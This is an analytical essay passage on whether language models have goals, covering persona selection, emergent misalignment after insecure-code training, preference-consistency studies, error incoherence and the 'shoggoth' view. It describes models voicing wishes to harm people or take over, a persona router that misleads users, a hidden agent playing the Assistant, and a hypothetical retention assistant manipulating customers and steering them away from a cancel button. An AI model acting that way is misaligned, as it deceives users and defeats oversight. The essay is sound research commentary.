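The idea that language models play characters is slightly older than ChatGPT. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay about what are now called base models. Janus argued that GPT simulated how a text would continue, much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold without favouring any outcome. Earlier writers on AI safety had instead imagined an agent with a goal of its own, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. One user got a poor answer to a question and a better one after asking how a very clever AI would answer it, because the text now called for a cleverer character. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds similarly described chatbots in *Nature* as role-playing.

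*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gave the idea its current name and collected evidence for it. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. A base model can predict the rest of such a story well only if it keeps track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training on a vast amount of text therefore teaches a model to simulate many personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the chatbot behaves.

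Marks and colleagues call it "fraught" to attribute goals to the network, but they think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as it does to talk about David's. Their reason is that knowing what the Assistant wants helps predict what it will do in new situations. Keeling and Street make a similar case for the beliefs of characters.

A character who exists for the length of a chat may still have a goal like the party's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that on this account the Assistant is a privileged persona in a post-trained model, unlike the fleeting roles of a base model. If the same character appears in every conversation with the same aim, its choices can serve one end for months, even though no conversation lasts more than an hour.

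### Training on insecure code

The persona selection model predicts that training a model on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. Developers should therefore ask what sort of character that is. In the best-known case, an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching.

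*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the experiment with four models. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
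| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every score substantially. Training on secure code also lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, so about a third of its 32-point drop with insecure code may come from the extra training itself. The scores are averages, so 67.7 could mean that most answers were fine and some were very bad, or that nearly all were slightly worse.

Marks and colleagues explain the result as an inference about character, in which the training examples are evidence about who is writing. In an illustration with invented figures, the odds that the Assistant is a saboteur start at 1 to 999. A saboteur plants a security hole in half of all replies, and a competent assistant leaves one by accident in 1 percent. Each insecure reply therefore multiplies the odds by 50, so after two they are 2,500 to 999 and "saboteur" is the more likely explanation. A saboteur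 also tends to say hostile things in social settings, so a model that learns to write insecure code this way becomes more hostile too.

The same arithmetic explains why rewording the request can prevent the effect. If the user asks for insecure code, a saboteur and a helpful assistant would both write it, so the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on such requests don't become broadly misaligned. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play rather than for actual bullying. They think training works roughly, though probably not exactly, like this kind of inference.

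On this explanation, training selects a whole voice in Bakhtin's sense, including its outlook. The word "hike" similarly moved a text towards the tenants' forum, but its effect lasted only for the rest of that text, whereas training changes the parameters. Some evidence from inside the network supports this explanation. Marks and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active in the misaligned versions. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening it made the misbehaviour worse, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

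Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training also damages a model's ability to represent characters, making all of them cruder. If training only replaced a pleasant Assistant with a nasty one, the model should still play other characters as before. To test this, they asked each model to answer 30 questions about morality in the role of each of 100 characters, ten times each. Before the training, 19 percent of GPT-4o's answers were at one end or the other of the six-point scale. Training on insecure code raised this to 73 percent, and training on secure code raised it to 48 percent. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, although secure code caused most of that loss too. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge.

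Selection could also explain their result more simply. A hostile or sarcastic performer who has to play a nurse may well make her a caricature. Distinguishing damage from caricature would require examining what the characters say more closely than a six-point scale allows.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the misbehaviour to an erosion of the model's safety training. On that view, no new voice takes over, and the old ones return because less is holding them back. But it is hard to see why training on insecure code written for a security class wouldn't have eroded the safety training too. Another explanation, suggested by research that Costa and Vicente cite, is that networks learn general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to code. Costa and Vicente also mention evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. After harmful training, a question's distance from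 the centre of the training data predicted how harmful the answer would be, while telling a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern.

Selection best explains the result of the control with educational code, so an outlook probably does come with a way of working. But answers to eight questions are closer to statements of intent than to actions, and a model that says it wants to rule the world may never do anything to bring that about.

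### Consistent choices between outcomes

Researchers have looked for goals more directly by asking models to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models say which of two they preferred. They repeated this for many pairs and tested whether a single scale of value, called a utility function, could account for the choices. In their version, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

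P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

Circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a piano, a piano to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot, can't be ranked on a single scale. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was less than 1 percent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

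Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and could lead to goal-directed behaviour. Their evidence does count against the idea that a model trained on millions of conflicting voices must choose haphazardly. But avoiding circular preferences does not require much, since a system that always picked the outcome earlier in the alphabet would avoid them too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it studied had highly transitive preferences between gambles, meaning few circular ones, but treats their sensitivity to irrelevant features of the question as a separate matter.

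The scale also shifts with the task. Trhlik and colleagues used the same method in their experiment with 50 outcomes. The overall order hardly changed between writing tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that each task draws on values from different parts of the training text, which would be an example of heteroglossia, though they didn't compare base models with post-trained ones.

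A ranking becomes a goal only if it affects what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first obtained rankings like those in the earlier study, and these predicted 94 percent of new choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know about the promises compared the entries. Those written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

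The models could have done better work, since their entries won 77 percent of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. An entry whose success would pay for something harmful won only 40.5 percent of the time against one with no sponsor. So the stated consequences had some influence, and the null result is narrower than it looks. Within each list, most of the outcomes that a model ranked low were still good, such as saving the lives of people from a less favoured country. A human writer who cared slightly more about one charity than another might also write equally good essays for both. Zhou and Ackerman are right that a consistent ranking isn't evidence of an incentive, but their experiment can't rule out incentives in general.

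### Errors that differ each time

If a model pursued the wrong goal, its failures should have a direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how often they do. Statisticians split a system's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". If a shop's software should charge £100 for a lamp but always charges £110, its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead charges £90 or £110 with equal probability, the average is correct and the variance is 100, so its error-incoherence is 1.

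Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science, programming and safety, collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was also true when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, though both were about equally accurate. In one family of models, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect that advanced systems will tend to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

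In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that this sort of incoherence has little to do with lacking a goal. In the lamp example, software that charges £99 or £101 at random also has an error-incoherence of 1, but it comes closer to the goal of charging £100 than the software that always charges £110. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the effect of reasoning length may come from the questions. A long argument can make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one can, whoever is arguing.

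The tests also had correct answers, and a wrong answer to a chemistry question is weak evidence about a system's goals. The party's treasurer might make a different mistake in the harbour accounts every year, and the party would still want the harbour dredged. The study is more informative about how well a system could pursue a goal, since small variations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging many attempts at a question reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but a system can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

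### Whether anything stands behind the character

The preferences in these experiments might belong to the Assistant or to something that plays it. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything outside the persona has goals. At one extreme is the view that a chatbot is a masked shoggoth, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network has its own goals, which may be inscrutable, and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor who makes Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors, except that a shoggoth needn't have a human psychology. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation, and that any goals are the Assistant's.

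The shoggoth is active, as Bakhtin required of an author, but it can overrule its character at any moment, whereas his polyphonic author gives up the last word. It is closer to a monologic novelist who uses a character as a mouthpiece. The operating-system view has no author, so nobody arranges anything, as with the base model's library of sermons and pamphlets. Marks and colleagues also mention a possibility nearer to ordinary fiction, in which the network continues a story whose plot requires a helpful AI to become corrupt. The Assistant wouldn't intend this, just as Golyadkin doesn't intend to meet his double.

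Some observations count against a strong version of the shoggoth. Outside a chat transcript, post-trained models mostly write like base models. When given only "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the technical data of a programming notebook, as if the sentence came from one. A hidden agent with plans would have no obvious reason to do this.

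Other observations count against a strict operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model must work out the odds of a dice roll, and if it lands tails, the model must help poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off at "it came up". The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the message, but the model's base model gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text in the user's turn. The network may have acted like a novelist who makes the coin land heads to protect the hero. But a defender of the operating-system view would say that the Assistant's traits might just leak into everything the network writes.

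In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a utility for each task, and found a direction in the models' internal states that predicted these utilities. Changing the internal state along this direction also changed the choices. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the direction at one task's words and subtracting it at the other's raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 1 percent to 99 percent.

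They then told the model to play other characters. An evil character's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), yet the direction found with the Assistant predicted the evil character's choices with a weak positive correlation (+0.24). The characters seem to share some machinery for marking an option as attractive, though they disagree about which options are attractive.

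If a single agent were playing every character, its own preferences might have influenced all of them in the same way, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. This is some evidence against the shoggoth, though an agent with alien goals might not care which of two chores it does, in which case the method would miss it. The sharing between characters also has limits, since in the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, almost nothing carried over between the Assistant and a sadistic character that the researchers had created by further training. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about large models from the result with Gemma.

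### Aims that no character has

Between the two extremes, Marks and colleagues describe a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. In their example, a base model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so in the second case the system misleads the user without either character being dishonest.

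A consistent persona does not prove that there is one underlying agent. If the model switches from one character, Alice, to another, Bob, who has the same manners, the user won't notice the change. The same courteous voice could also come from a network that merely runs the character, or from an actor with other plans who has not yet had a reason to break character. A company that interviews its email assistant about honesty learns about the character who answers, and has to check separately that the same character handles the difficult cases.

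A system that learned from millions of people who wanted different things can still pursue a goal of its own. If the company rewards the assistant whenever a customer who meant to cancel decides to stay, the model might learn to be warm with lonely customers, baffled by technical ones and stern with anyone who seems easily embarrassed. Each of these voices has a source in the training text, and none of them needs to contain a wish to trap anybody. A reader of Bakhtin would find a rich variety of social languages in the emails, but the aim would show up in the cancellation figures. It would be clearer still if the company added a cancel button to its website and the assistant began sending customers a link to a different page.
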